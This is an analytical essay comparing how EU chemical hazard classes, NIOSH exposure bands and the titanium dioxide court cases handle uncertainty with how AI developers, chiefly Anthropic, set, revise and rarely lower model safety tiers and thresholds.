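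In Tier 2, the user searches listed databases for nine kinds of harm, including cancer, reproductive harm and skin irritation. The user assigns a band for each kind that has data, and the strictest of these becomes the chemical's overall band. Before relying on it, the user has to check whether there are enough data. In a draft for peer review, NIOSH's *The Tier 2 Occupational Exposure Banding Process* sets out a scoring system for this:

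| Kind of harm with data available | Points |
|---|---|
| Cancer (measured potency) | 30 |
| Cancer (category only) | 20, or 30 if it leads to band E |
| Reproductive and developmental harm | 30 |
| Damage to organs from repeated exposure | 30 |
| Skin allergy | 10 |
| Genetic damage | 5 |
| Airway allergy | 5 |
| Acute toxicity | 5 |
| Skin irritation or corrosion | 5 |
| Eye irritation or corrosion | 5 |

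A chemical that scores fewer than 30 of the possible 125 points goes to Tier 3, where a toxicologist or an experienced hygienist judges all the evidence. The points mostly depend on which data exist rather than what they show, except that a cancer category that leads to band E, the strictest band, earns 30 points instead of 20. But if any kind of harm leads to band E, the chemical goes into that band whatever its score. NIOSH considered even very limited signs of high toxicity a good enough reason to use the strictest band until more data arrive.

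A chemical can pass without data on any of the more serious kinds of harm, although the draft describes the pass mark as a way to ensure data on at least one. One with data on all six of the less heavily weighted harms scores 35 and passes, even if nobody has studied whether it causes cancer, reproductive harm or organ damage. A chemical with data on organ damage alone also passes, and could then move from band C to band A with no information about cancer. Because the score is written down, though, anyone can find such gaps and argue for a higher pass mark.

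NIOSH also tested the method on chemicals that already had exposure limits, checking whether each chemical's band contained the limit or was stricter. Tier 1 bands met this test for 91% of 606 chemicals, which leaves about 55 with bands that were too loose. Tier 2 bands met it for 98% of over 130 chemicals. The team's criterion for accepting Tier 1 had been 80%, according to The Synergist's *The Banding Marches On* (2014), which describes an earlier comparison with roughly 800 chemicals.

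These figures are reassuring only about how often the bands were too lenient. A rule that put every chemical in band E would be useless, yet it would score 100% because band E has no lower limit. To judge accuracy, an employer would also need to know how often the bands were much too strict. Lentz and colleagues call the comparison imperfect, since official limits may also reflect what factories can afford and what instruments can measure, while the bands reflect health alone.

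Another problem is that the test covered only chemicals that already had limits, while the method is meant for chemicals without them. Regulators usually set limits for chemicals they know a fair amount about. When data on one kind of harm are missing, the user leaves that harm out, so a poorly studied chemical has fewer chances to receive a strict band. Lentz and colleagues write that banding is stricter by design than methods that use more data. That may make up for the gaps, but a test on better-studied chemicals can't show whether it does.

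### Assuming the unknown resembles the known

Many products are mixtures, and a supplier may know the toxicity of some ingredients but not others. For acute toxicity, CLP handles this with a formula. Each ingredient has an acute toxicity estimate (ATE), usually the dose that kills half the animals in a test, so a lower ATE means a stronger poison. For products that might be swallowed, the upper ATE limits in milligrams per kilogram of body weight are 5 for Category 1, 50 for Category 2, 300 for Category 3 and 2,000 for Category 4.

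If the supplier has data on every ingredient, the mixture's ATE follows from

100 / ATE(mixture) = sum of *C* / ATE for each toxic ingredient,

where *C* is the ingredient's percentage of the mixture. Harmless ingredients such as water add nothing to the sum.

Suppose a cleaning product is 50% water, 30% an ingredient with an ATE of 100, and 20% an ingredient with no toxicity data. The toxic ingredient contributes 30/100, or 0.3. If the supplier ignores the unknown part, the mixture's ATE is 100/0.3 = 333, which puts it in Category 4. The label would have the word "Warning" and the phrase "Harmful if swallowed".

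CLP lets the supplier ignore the unknown part only if it is at most 10% of the mixture. Above that, the supplier must subtract the unknown percentage from the 100 on the left side of the formula. The ATE becomes 80/0.3 = 267, and the product moves to Category 3. Its label now has the word "Danger" and the phrase "Toxic if swallowed".

The correction has a simple meaning. It gives the same answer as assuming that the unknown 20% has the same ATE as the mixture as a whole, 267. Without the correction, the supplier would be treating the unknown part as if it were water. The real answer depends on what the unknown ingredient is:

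| If the unknown 20% were | ATE of the mixture | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 333 | 4 |
| As toxic as the mixture as a whole (the legal assumption) | 267 | 3 |
| As toxic as the known ingredient (ATE 100) | 200 | 3 |
| A strong poison (ATE 10) | 43 | 2 |
| An extremely strong poison (ATE 1) | 4.9 | 1 |

So the default is moderate, which makes it too strict if the unknown ingredient is harmless and far too lenient if it is a strong poison. The default makes sense if most ingredients without data are fairly ordinary, but it would be a bad rule where the unknown part was likely to contain the worst danger.

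Exceeding the 10% limit by one percentage point can also change a product's category. With exactly 10% of the unstudied ingredient and more water to make up the difference, the product has an ATE of 333, which puts it in Category 4, labelled "Harmful". With 11%, the ATE is 89/0.3 = 297, which puts it in Category 3, labelled "Toxic".

The formula has a more serious weakness when all the known ingredients are harmless. If a product is half water and half unstudied material, it has no known toxic ingredient to put into the formula, so the sum is zero and the product gets no acute toxicity class. The correction for unknown ingredients doesn't help, because it only scales up a danger the supplier already knows about.

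CLP partly makes up for this on the label. If an ingredient without any usable data accounts for 1% or more of a mixture, the supplier has to print what percentage of the mixture consists of ingredients of unknown acute toxicity. The buyer of the half-unknown product would see no poison warning but would see that the toxicity of half of it is unknown. That is more honest than giving only a class, although a shopper may not know what to do with the information.

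Suppliers often know only an ingredient's category, not its exact ATE. CLP then gives them a number to use that is nearer the dangerous end of the category's range. An ingredient in Category 3, which covers ATEs from 50 to 300, counts as 100. One in Category 4, which covers 300 to 2,000, counts as 500. The number for Category 2 is 5, which is also the upper limit of Category 1. ECHA points out that a mixture made entirely of Category 2 ingredients would therefore be wrongly classified as Category 1, so CLP has a separate rule that if all the ingredients belong to one category, the mixture does too.

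### Leaving a substance unclassified

A single substance with no data usually gets no hazard class. Product law can be more lenient than waste law here, and the two differ in other ways too. The advocate general who advised the European Court of Justice in the Verlezza case noted that whether a material counts as hazardous can depend on whether it is waste or a product.

A substance may lack an acute toxicity class because nobody has tested it, because the tests are too poor or contradictory to support a decision, or because good tests show that the lethal dose is above the highest limit for any class. Only the last reason is evidence of low acute toxicity, but a customer can't tell the three apart because none of them leads to a warning on the label.

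The flowchart in ECHA's draft guidance distinguishes missing data from data that don't warrant classification. The first step is to check whether there is any information with which to evaluate acute toxicity. If there isn't, the result is "Classification not possible". If there is, and the lethal dose is above all the limits, the result is "No classification". Recording "Classification not possible" lets later readers know that the substance's acute toxicity is still unresolved. But neither result puts a warning on the label, so the difference is easy to forget once the substance is on sale.

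Even a substance with test results can look safer than it is. The guidance describes tests in which solid butynediol killed no rats when researchers put 5,000 milligrams per kilogram on their skin. Dissolved in water, it killed half the male rats at 659 milligrams per kilogram and half the females at 1,240. Someone with only the results for the solid would have concluded that butynediol needed no class for skin contact, but the figure for the males puts the solution in Category 3.

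Readers could easily misread an AI model's tier in the same way. A model may have no extra safeguards against cyber attacks because the developer found it weak, because the results were unclear, or because the developer had no threshold for cyber attacks, as was the case at Anthropic in 2025. A reader can't tell which reason applies from the tier alone.

One argument for leaving untested substances unclassified is that if they all carried a cancer warning, customers would learn to ignore such warnings, and the substances that do cause cancer would be harder to pick out. This argument is stronger when another rule forces companies to produce the missing data, as REACH does for many substances sold in large amounts, than when nobody is required to investigate.

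### Replacing a default with data

Every default assumption needs a rule about what evidence is good enough to replace it. A company can avoid the assumption with a single favorable study if the standard is too low, but has no reason to run tests if the standard is too high to meet.

For mixtures, CLP ranks the kinds of evidence. Valid tests on the whole mixture come first, then data on similar tested mixtures, then data on the ingredients. The correction for unknown ingredients comes last, and before using it the supplier should try to estimate the missing figure from indirect evidence, such as read-across or tests run for another purpose. In one of ECHA's examples, an ingredient had no acute toxicity test, but rats had received 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of it a day for five days without dying or becoming seriously ill. Two of those doses fell within about 24 hours, so the lethal dose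 must be above 2,000 milligrams per kilogram, and the supplier can leave the ingredient out of the sum.

Under waste law also, if a holder has both a test result and a calculation, the test result prevails. But it should take priority only if the test suits the substance. Rats are not sensitive to methanol poisoning, so ECHA advises classifiers to use expert judgement before relying on a rat test of a mixture that contains methanol.

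Classifiers sometimes have to estimate how toxic a chemical is on the skin from what happens when rats swallow it. Under the draft guidance, they assume as a worst case that all of the chemical passes through the skin, unless valid data show lower absorption. But assuming that the gut also absorbs all of it can make the chemical look safer on the skin than it is. Suppose that swallowing 200 milligrams per kilogram kills the rats. If the gut absorbs all of it, the lethal amount inside the body is 200 milligrams per kilogram. If the gut absorbs only half, the lethal amount is 100, and a smaller dose through the skin would be enough to kill. Anyone writing a "worst-case" default therefore has to check whether each assumption makes the estimated hazard higher or lower.

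The disagreement over talc was partly about when to set a default aside. RAC kept the assumption that tumours in rats are relevant to people, while HSE thought the possibility of lung overload was enough to weaken it. CLP calls for "robust" data in such cases but does not define the word numerically.

NIOSH's pass mark of 30 points is much more definite. A Tier 2 result can replace a Tier 1 band with a looser or a stricter one, and the draft recommends checking for new data every six months. But the score measures the amount of evidence and barely reflects its quality. An ideal rule would probably combine a fixed minimum like this with a judgement of the studies' quality.

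### Who gains from not knowing?

Defaults also affect how much anyone finds out. A company deciding whether to test a substance can compare the cost of the test, *T*, with the cost of living under a strict class, *B*. Let *q* be the company's own estimate of the chance that the test will clear the substance. Under a strict default, the test pays for itself if

*qB* > *T*.

If the class would cost €2 million and the test €400,000, the company should test whenever it thinks the chance of a good result is above 20%.

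Under a lenient default, an untested chemical starts out unclassified, so a test can only leave the company's position unchanged or make it worse. The expected cost of testing is *T* + (1 − *q*)*B*. A company would have no reason to run even a free test unless it cared about its customers for their own sake, feared lawsuits, or had a legal duty to test.

A strict default should also become more accurate over time, because companies usually know something about their own products. Those that expect a good result will pay for the test, and those that expect a bad one will accept the strict class, so the substances that remain under the default should be more dangerous on average than those that leave it. This works less well for products with small sales. If the strict class costs a small firm €100,000 a year and the firm plans to sell the product for three years, a €400,000 test is not worthwhile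 even if success is certain. A harmless product then keeps its warning, or the firm stops selling it.

Several of the rules above encourage some suppliers to investigate unknown ingredients and discourage others. The supplier of the cleaning product has a good reason to investigate, because showing that half of the unknown 20% is harmless would bring the product back to Category 4. The supplier of the half-water product has no such reason, because investigating could add a class and, at best, would only remove the statement about unknown toxicity.

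NIOSH's method has a similar problem. Tier 1 encourages further research, since a chemical can't reach band A or B without it. But once a chemical has 30 points in Tier 2, data on another kind of harm can only leave the band unchanged or make it stricter. An employer who wants a looser band then has a reason to stop looking for new harms and instead seek better data on the harm with the worst result, which could loosen the band.

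In waste law, the choice of code alone won't deter holders from staying ignorant, so prosecutors and inspectors have to. The European Court of Justice warned that a holder who fails to gather information risks breaking the law if the waste later turns out to have been hazardous, but a holder who expects nobody to check may still prefer not to know.

A strict default encourages testing only if test results could justify a less strict classification. The complaint about *probatio diabolica* was most persuasive on this point, because a producer who can never prove that waste is safe has no reason to analyse it. The Court limited the search to substances that might reasonably be present, which gave holders a task they could finish. AI developers face much the same difficulty, since no set of tests covers every way to misuse a model. If nobody specifies what testing would be enough, a developer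 that already has the stricter safeguards may reasonably decide to keep them and save the cost of testing.

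## How is a chemical's classification changed or overturned?

A class, whether strict or lenient, is easier to accept if later evidence can change it. In the EU, how hard it is to change a class depends mostly on who set it. A supplier that classified its own product can change the class itself. Only the European Commission can change a harmonised class, which binds every supplier, though a court can annul it. A harmonised cancer class for the white pigment titanium dioxide took effect about five years after France proposed one, and a court ruling ended it almost four years later.

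### When suppliers change their own classification

Article 15 of CLP requires a supplier to re-evaluate its product in light of new information. The supplier applies the result itself, and no authority has to approve the change, whether it makes the classification stricter or more lenient. Buyers don't see the change until the supplier updates the label, which is why much of the recent lawmaking has been about how long suppliers may take to do so.

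CLP originally set no fixed deadline for putting a stricter class on the label. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2865* (2024), which revised CLP, introduced one. A supplier that concluded its product was more dangerous would have to update the label without undue delay and within six months. The limit for other changes, such as a move to a milder class, stayed at 18 months.

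The six-month limit will probably never apply. It was due to start on 1 July 2026, but in October 2025 the Parliament voted to postpone the relabelling rules to January 2028, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament validates postponement of application dates for revision of ‘CLP’ regulation*. By then the Commission had proposed a broader simplification law that would drop the fixed limit and require only that suppliers act without undue delay. The Parliament sought 18 months for every kind of change in the negotiations, according to *Simplification of certain requirements and procedures for chemical products (Omnibus VI)*. In June 2026 the negotiators settled on 15 months for changes to a stricter class, according to the agreed text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

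The European Parliament adopted the law on 22 October 2026, as Premium Beauty News's *EU* (2026) reported, and the Council approved it in November. The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026) reports that the law should appear in the EU's Official Journal before the end of the year and that it moves the start of the revised rules to 1 January 2030. Until then, suppliers must act "without undue delay" when a chemical moves to a stricter class.

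According to the agreed text, the limit is longer because small firms often pay outside printers and fold-out labels take time to produce. Dobler (2026), in *Chemikalien-Omnibus*, puts the savings from the whole law at €363 million or more. These costs are real, but they are unrelated to the quality of the evidence. A supplier could decide that a solvent is a suspected carcinogen and still have more than a year to tell the people using it. Suppliers must still avoid undue delay, so a firm that can print new labels in a month is supposed to do so, but an inspector will find that duty much harder to enforce than a fixed date.

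The 2024 revision also addresses suppliers who classify the same substance differently. The European Parliament and Council noted that some of these differences are justified, but that others come from entries nobody has updated. A supplier that notifies ECHA of a class either milder or stricter than the strictest one already in the public inventory for that hazard now has to give a reason.

One cautious supplier can therefore make others explain their classifications. The revision doesn't specify what counts as a good enough reason, but it requires ECHA to ask for a correction when the agency considers an entry incomplete, incorrect or obsolete. Suppliers must notify ECHA within six months of deciding to change a class, and their names are normally public, partly so that those who disagree know whom to contact. The 2026 simplification law doesn't change these rules.

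### Changing a harmonised classification

Suppliers may not do their own classification for a hazard that a harmonised class already covers. This applies whether a company has evidence that its product is more or less hazardous than the official class. To use a different class, the company has to get the law changed under Article 37 of CLP.

A national authority can propose a new class or a change to an existing one. Since the law was revised in 2024, the Commission can also ask ECHA or the European Food Safety Authority to prepare a proposal, because national authorities have few people to spare for the work. Companies can submit a proposal directly to ECHA only if the substance has no harmonised class yet for the hazard in question. If it has one, a company with new information that may change that class must take its proposal to an authority in one of the countries where the substance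 is sold.

A company that wants a class lowered needs a national authority to sponsor the request, although it can choose among all the countries where it does business. An authority may refuse, but it now has to give ECHA its reasons. ECHA shares them with the other national authorities, which should make it harder for a company to try one country after another unnoticed.

To start the process, a company needs only new information that could change the chemical's class. The proposal must set out the relevant evidence in a standard format, and experts then apply the same criteria as for a first classification. ECHA announces a planned proposal within a week of hearing about it and later invites public comments. ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment (RAC) then gives an opinion, and the Commission makes the final decision (ECHA, *Harmonisation of Classification and Labelling*, 2023). The Commission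 also consults experts from each member state, and its decision takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects.

| Stage | Time allowed now | Titanium dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal reaches ECHA | No limit | 2016 |
| RAC adopts an opinion | 18 months from receiving the proposal | 2017 |
| Commission adopts an act | "Preferably" by the end of the calendar year after RAC's opinion is published | October 2019 |
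| Parliament or Council may object | 2 months, or 4 if extended | No objection |
| Suppliers must comply | Usually 18 months after the act enters into force | October 2021 |

If everyone uses all the time available, the procedure takes from just over four to just over five years, depending on when in the year RAC publishes its opinion. That excludes the time needed to write the proposal. The procedure for titanium dioxide took about five years, so it was not unusually slow by this measure. The Commission took about nine months longer than the current target allows, but that target didn't exist at the time.

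RAC has a firm limit of 18 months, which REACH Online's *Article 37* quotes from the older text of the law, while the Commission has a much softer target. During the negotiations on the 2024 revision, the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, asked for a time limit on the Commission and a fee for companies that ask to change an existing harmonised class (EEB, 2024). The final version says only "without undue delay, and preferably" by the end of the following year, and it adds no such fee to the rule on changing a class.

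The Commission groups many substances into one act. In 2025 it announced a draft based on opinions RAC published in 2024, according to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025). The draft added 38 harmonised classifications and modified 10. Revisions were about a fifth of the total, which suggests that regulators spend most of their effort on substances that do not yet have a harmonised classification. A company with evidence against an existing classification has to compete with those substances for regulators' attention.

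The 2024 revision also created a shortcut for some substances that EU authorities had already identified under other laws as hormone disruptors or as persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic. The Commission can give them a harmonised class without asking RAC for another opinion. Lawmakers reasoned that experts had already assessed these substances against equivalent criteria, so a second assessment would duplicate that work. That is sensible, but the shortcut can only be used to add a class. If a substance later turned out not to meet the criteria, removing its class would require the full procedure.

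### Titanium dioxide

France's national agency for food, environmental and occupational health proposed Category 1B for titanium dioxide in 2016. RAC chose Category 2 instead, relying on lung tumours in rats despite reassuring studies of workers. In October 2019 the Commission adopted RAC's category for powders in which at least 1% of the material is particles no more than 10 micrometres across, which are small enough to breathe in. The labelling duty began on 1 October 2021, according to BKV's *Titanium dioxide classified as non-carcinogenic*.

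Companies that make, import, supply or use the pigment challenged the classification in the EU's General Court. Their case depended on one rat experiment, the Heinrich study, which had been decisive for RAC's opinion, as Chambers' *Titanium dioxide general court strikes down classification as human carcinogen* explains. Their best argument was about the density of the particles.

Density matters because of lung overload, the problem that also divided experts over talc. Experimenters measure the dust by weight, but its volume determines when the cells that clear the lungs fill up. Solid titanium dioxide weighs roughly 4 grams per cubic centimetre, but fine particles tend to clump together with gaps between them. If gaps make up 60% of a clump, its density is only 1.6 grams per cubic centimetre, and the same weight of dust takes up two and a half times as much room. An assessor who uses too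 high a density could conclude that the rats' lungs were coping when they were overloaded, and treat the tumours as stronger evidence than they are.

In November 2022 the General Court annulled the classification. It found that RAC had not properly considered density when it interpreted the Heinrich study, so the study was not reliable enough to support the result. The Commission had made the same mistake by relying on RAC. The General Court decided that this was a "manifest error", the only ground on which EU judges overturn a scientific assessment, since they are not supposed to redo it themselves.

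As a second reason, the court held that the Commission had failed to meet CLP's requirement that a substance be placed in a cancer class only if causing cancer is one of its intrinsic properties.

France and the Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had exceeded the limits of judicial review (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025, *European Court of Justice Upholds Decision Annulling Harmonized Classification and Labeling*). In February 2025 Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the Court of Justice on the case, recommended reversing the annulment (Mondaq, *Titanium dioxide the Court of Justice upholds the annulment of TiO₂ classification*). The Court doesn't have to follow such advice, and on 1 August 2025 it upheld the annulment.

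The judges did accept part of the appeal. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification* (2025), the General Court should not have decided for itself whether RAC had chosen an appropriate density for particles that clump, because that question needed a scientific assessment. But the General Court was entitled to find that RAC had failed to take all the relevant factors into account when it assessed the study, and that was enough to annul the classification.

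The scientific body therefore has to identify and address the facts that could change its reading of an important study. The courts did not prescribe an answer, so RAC could presumably examine clumping properly, explain why it still thinks the tumours are relevant, and recommend Category 2 again. The requirement seems fair for a classification that depends so heavily on one experiment, and outsiders can check whether RAC has met it if the committee publishes its reasoning.

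The Court's distinction is less clear than it looks, though. If clumping changed the volume of the dust by only 1%, nobody would call it a manifest error to leave it out. A judge who treats the omission as serious must therefore already have a scientific view about how much density matters. Bailleux makes a related criticism in a legal analysis of the judgment. He thinks the Court relied on conceptual distinctions because it was reluctant to carry out a genuine review for manifest error.

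The Court of Justice did not examine the General Court's second reason, about intrinsic properties, because the first was sufficient, so the question could easily return. If dust causes tumours only by piling up in the lungs, one can argue that the cause is the amount of dust and not a property of the substance. Anyone opposing a cancer classification for talc could make the same argument. But workers inhale these substances as powders, and a rule that ignored particle effects would leave them without a warning about a real danger.

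The two courts removed titanium dioxide's carcinogen classification because of a flaw in the reasoning behind it. Neither court found that the pigment does not cause cancer, so BKV's headline that it had been "classified as non-carcinogenic" is wrong. Suppliers must again classify the substance themselves. Each still has to weigh the rat tumours against the worker studies, and one that comes to RAC's conclusion should still use Category 2.

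The harmonised labelling duty ended with the August 2025 judgment, as eco-INSTITUT (2025) told its customers. It had lasted 46 months, the last 32 of them after a court had ruled the classification unlawful. The companies brought their cases in 2020, so removing the classification took about as long as imposing it.

### Is it harder to move down than up?

On paper, the procedure for changing a harmonised class is the same whether the change makes it stricter or looser, but the evidence rules differ. The clearest example is the concentration at which a hazardous ingredient makes a whole product hazardous, for which CLP sets general limits. Under the revised Article 10, a supplier *must* set a stricter limit if "adequate and reliable" information shows that the ingredient is dangerous at lower concentrations. The supplier *may* set a looser limit only "in exceptional circumstances" and with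 information that is "adequate, reliable and conclusive".

A similar rule covers substances with several constituents, such as many industrial products. For cancer, inherited mutations, reproductive harm and hormone disruption, suppliers must base the classification on what they know about each constituent. A test on the whole substance counts if it shows one of these harms, but a test that shows no harm cannot override the evidence about a constituent.

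There is a good statistical reason for this, although it looks unfair to the supplier. Suppose a constituent makes up 2% of a substance and, when tested alone at a high dose, causes tumours in 20% of the animals. In a test of the whole substance at the same total dose, each animal receives a fiftieth as much of the constituent. If the effect is proportional to the dose, only 0.4% of the animals will develop tumours from it. A group of 50 then has about an 82% chance of showing no such tumours, so a clean result would be almost uninformative.

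Lawmakers exempted chemically unmodified substances extracted from plants. They wanted time to evaluate scientifically whether the rule is appropriate for these substances, since some constituents may have hazards in isolation that the whole extract does not show. The Commission must report on this by December 2029.

Whether IARC moves a substance up or down also depends on the kind of evidence that appears. Talc moved up in 2024 after the working group found strong evidence about how it could cause cancer. A substance can move down when new studies weaken an earlier finding, but a sound study that found tumours in rats remains part of the evidence however many others find none. The surest way to lower a classification is usually to show that the tumours arise in a way that doesn't apply to people, as with some kidney tumours in male rats, but explaining how tumours arise takes much more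 work than finding them.

Some of this difficulty would exist even if the rules treated adding and removing a classification alike. Suppose again that a substance should be classified whenever its probability of being dangerous is above 1%, and that a good study detects a real effect 84% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. A substance that starts at 0.1% rises to about 1.7% after one positive study, which is enough to classify it. One that starts at 20% falls to about 4% after one negative study, and it takes a second negative study to bring it below 1%.

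The gap is much larger with weaker studies. If each study has only a 24% chance of detecting an effect, it takes 15 independent negative results to lower the probability that the chemical has the effect from 20% to below 1%. The gap would exist even without a special rule, because the threshold is low and weak negative studies can show so little.

That makes the extra hurdles harder to justify than the basic caution. The 1% threshold already reflects how much worse it is to miss a danger, and weighing the studies properly already discounts the weak ones. An assessor who also demands "conclusive" evidence before lowering a class is counting the same caution twice. The class can then stay in place after the probability of danger has fallen well below the level that would have justified assigning it.

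The best argument for the extra hurdles is that suppliers often apply them to their own products. A company that sets its own looser concentration limit benefits from the decision and needs no prior approval, so it makes sense to ask more of it. This argument is weaker for harmonised classes, where RAC weighs the evidence and others can comment. There, the general rule that lowering concern takes more complete information than raising it is a useful reminder that weak negative studies prove little. It should not be used to give those studies even less weight once the experts have accounted for their weakness.

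The ability to pay also affects who can use these procedures. The challengers in the titanium dioxide case were all companies that make, import, supply or use the pigment, and workers who breathe in a dust seldom have a comparable budget for lawyers. The parties best equipped to go to court therefore usually want a milder class, even though the evidence rules may favour keeping a strict one. The EEB asked for an article on access to justice in the 2024 revision, but the final version does not have one.

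## How can an AI model's tier be changed or contested?

A chemical supplier can reassess its own product but can't rewrite the criteria, which are set in law. An AI developer can do both. Anthropic has rewritten its criteria several times since 2023, but there seems to be no public case of any developer moving a released model to a lower tier. Outsiders who disagree with a company's tier can publish objections but can't overturn it. However, the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission classify some models itself.

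### Has any model moved down?

When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, it kept the option of removing the protections if the model proved to be below the threshold. Under its later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), however, the company will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that reach the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. The policy sets out no procedure for showing that a model is below that threshold.

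Developers also have little reason to pay for a study that could lower a model's tier. A convincing study of a 2025 model would take many months, and by then most customers would be using a successor that needs the safeguards more.

The closest case to a lowered tier is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the blocking by rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts and retraining it (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In the company's tests, this cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

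Anthropic loosened the safeguard because the classifier had become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. Its view of the danger had not changed, and in the same announcement it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift.

This strengthens the case for keeping a high tier. If missing a danger is 99 times as bad as assigning a needlessly high tier, the higher tier is the better choice once the probability of danger passes 1%. Reducing the harm from a needlessly high tier by 85% lowers that threshold to about 0.15%. The real change would be smaller, since blocked questions are only part of that harm, and there would be no gain if the new classifier missed more of the dangerous requests.

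### Thresholds that disappeared

Anthropic has changed its criteria much more than it has moved models between tiers. The first version of its policy, in 2023, set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, and reaching it would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more tests, because it had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

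The same revision extended the maximum interval between rounds of testing from three months to six. Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late under the old limit. The company argued that the shorter interval produced rushed and inferior tests, which is plausible, but it was also relaxing a rule it had just broken.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a more important threshold, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job, in version 3.0 of its policy. It had decided two weeks earlier that Claude Opus 4.6 was below that threshold. The only threshold left for AI research was far higher, requiring a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. GovAI points out that Anthropic also dropped its promise to produce a written argument about misaligned models if a model crossed the old threshold.

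Anthropic had already written something similar for Claude Opus 4.6, and its new Risk Reports include some of the same material, so the practical loss was probably small. But the company never had to decide what to do when it could no longer rule out that a model had reached the old threshold, which had looked like the next difficult case.

Version 3.0 also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the list of dangers, without giving a reason. GovAI guesses that Anthropic no longer thinks they are likely to lead to a catastrophe. A chemical regulator would normally have to give reasons for deleting a hazard class.

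### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company would add safeguards and use the evidence to convince governments and competitors to act too. This didn't work because models entered the "zone of ambiguity" and the company had no clear evidence to offer. A company can add safeguards to its own model because it is unsure of the risk, but it is much harder to persuade a rival to do so for that reason.

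The company's other two reasons were that American politics had turned against regulation and that one company might not be able to build the safeguards for higher levels alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which described the strictest of its security levels, SL5, as "currently not possible". The company could have written an ASL-4 standard that was easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of having one.

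Anthropic stopped defining future AI Safety Levels (ASLs), though it still uses the ASL labels for safeguards that already exist. For more capable models, its policy now describes what a developer should be able to argue, such as that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. This is more flexible than a list of controls, which might well require the wrong ones if written years ahead. However, the policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good argument. Without an outside judge, the developer making the argument also decides whether it is good enough.

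The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter, and would probably require security roughly at RAND's fourth level, SL4. Anthropic promises to delay a model to meet the industry standard only if it has a clear lead in the most capable models, or to match competitors that have all made a strong case for their own safety.

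Version 2.2 was a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. GovAI was at first particularly concerned about losing this language, because its removal makes the release of an unacceptably risky model more likely. But GovAI was less worried than some other critics, partly because it already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and partly because the commitment had always been conditional. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

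GovAI also reports a better argument for the change. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to build very expensive safeguards or even stop work, which gave it a strong incentive not to declare anything. With lighter consequences, a company should be more willing to say when it thinks a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's finding in November 2026 that it had met the AI research threshold fits this argument quite well, but the finding also had less effect than it would have had under the old rules.

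It mostly triggered a set of plans that Anthropic grades itself. One was to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with bounties run between April and September. That is real progress on a fairly specific target. But Anthropic chose the comparison, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) had noted in August that the UK's AI Security Institute seemed much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources.

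### Rewording the thresholds

Anthropic revised the policy four more times in under five months, and three of those revisions changed the wording of a threshold.

| Version | In force from | Main change to the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Replaces two AI research thresholds with one, separates known from novel weapons, and drops radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Makes clear that AI capabilities must improve twice as fast, and that a doubling of researchers' productivity is not enough |
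| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | None (changes the rules on outside review) |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Narrows the novel weapons threshold from significant help to replacing scarce experts |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Excludes cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress is steady or slowing |

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of gains into one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at the doubled rate therefore brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the rate with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models.

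Version 3.4 then clarified how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut the pace of progress to 60% of normal, but AI tools double it to 120%. The threshold is not met, because Anthropic intends it to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall pace is evidence against that. This makes sense while the shortage lasts, but if it ended suddenly, progress could jump to twice the normal rate before the safeguards were in place. The policy also counts a doubling that the company expects, but this helps only if someone foresees the end of the shortage.

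The change took effect a week before the cut-off date of a Risk Report that put the acceleration at just under twofold. Anthropic attributes the change to questions raised in discussion, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nothing suggests that this explanation is false, but outsiders have no good way to check it.

Revising the novel weapons threshold had a clearer effect on the outcome. To meet it, a model must now "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where before it only had to "significantly help" capable groups. Anthropic has in mind a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but, without the model, would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

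In its August Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but found that they did not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Under the old wording, it would have been hard to acknowledge this possible uplift and still conclude that the models were below the threshold.

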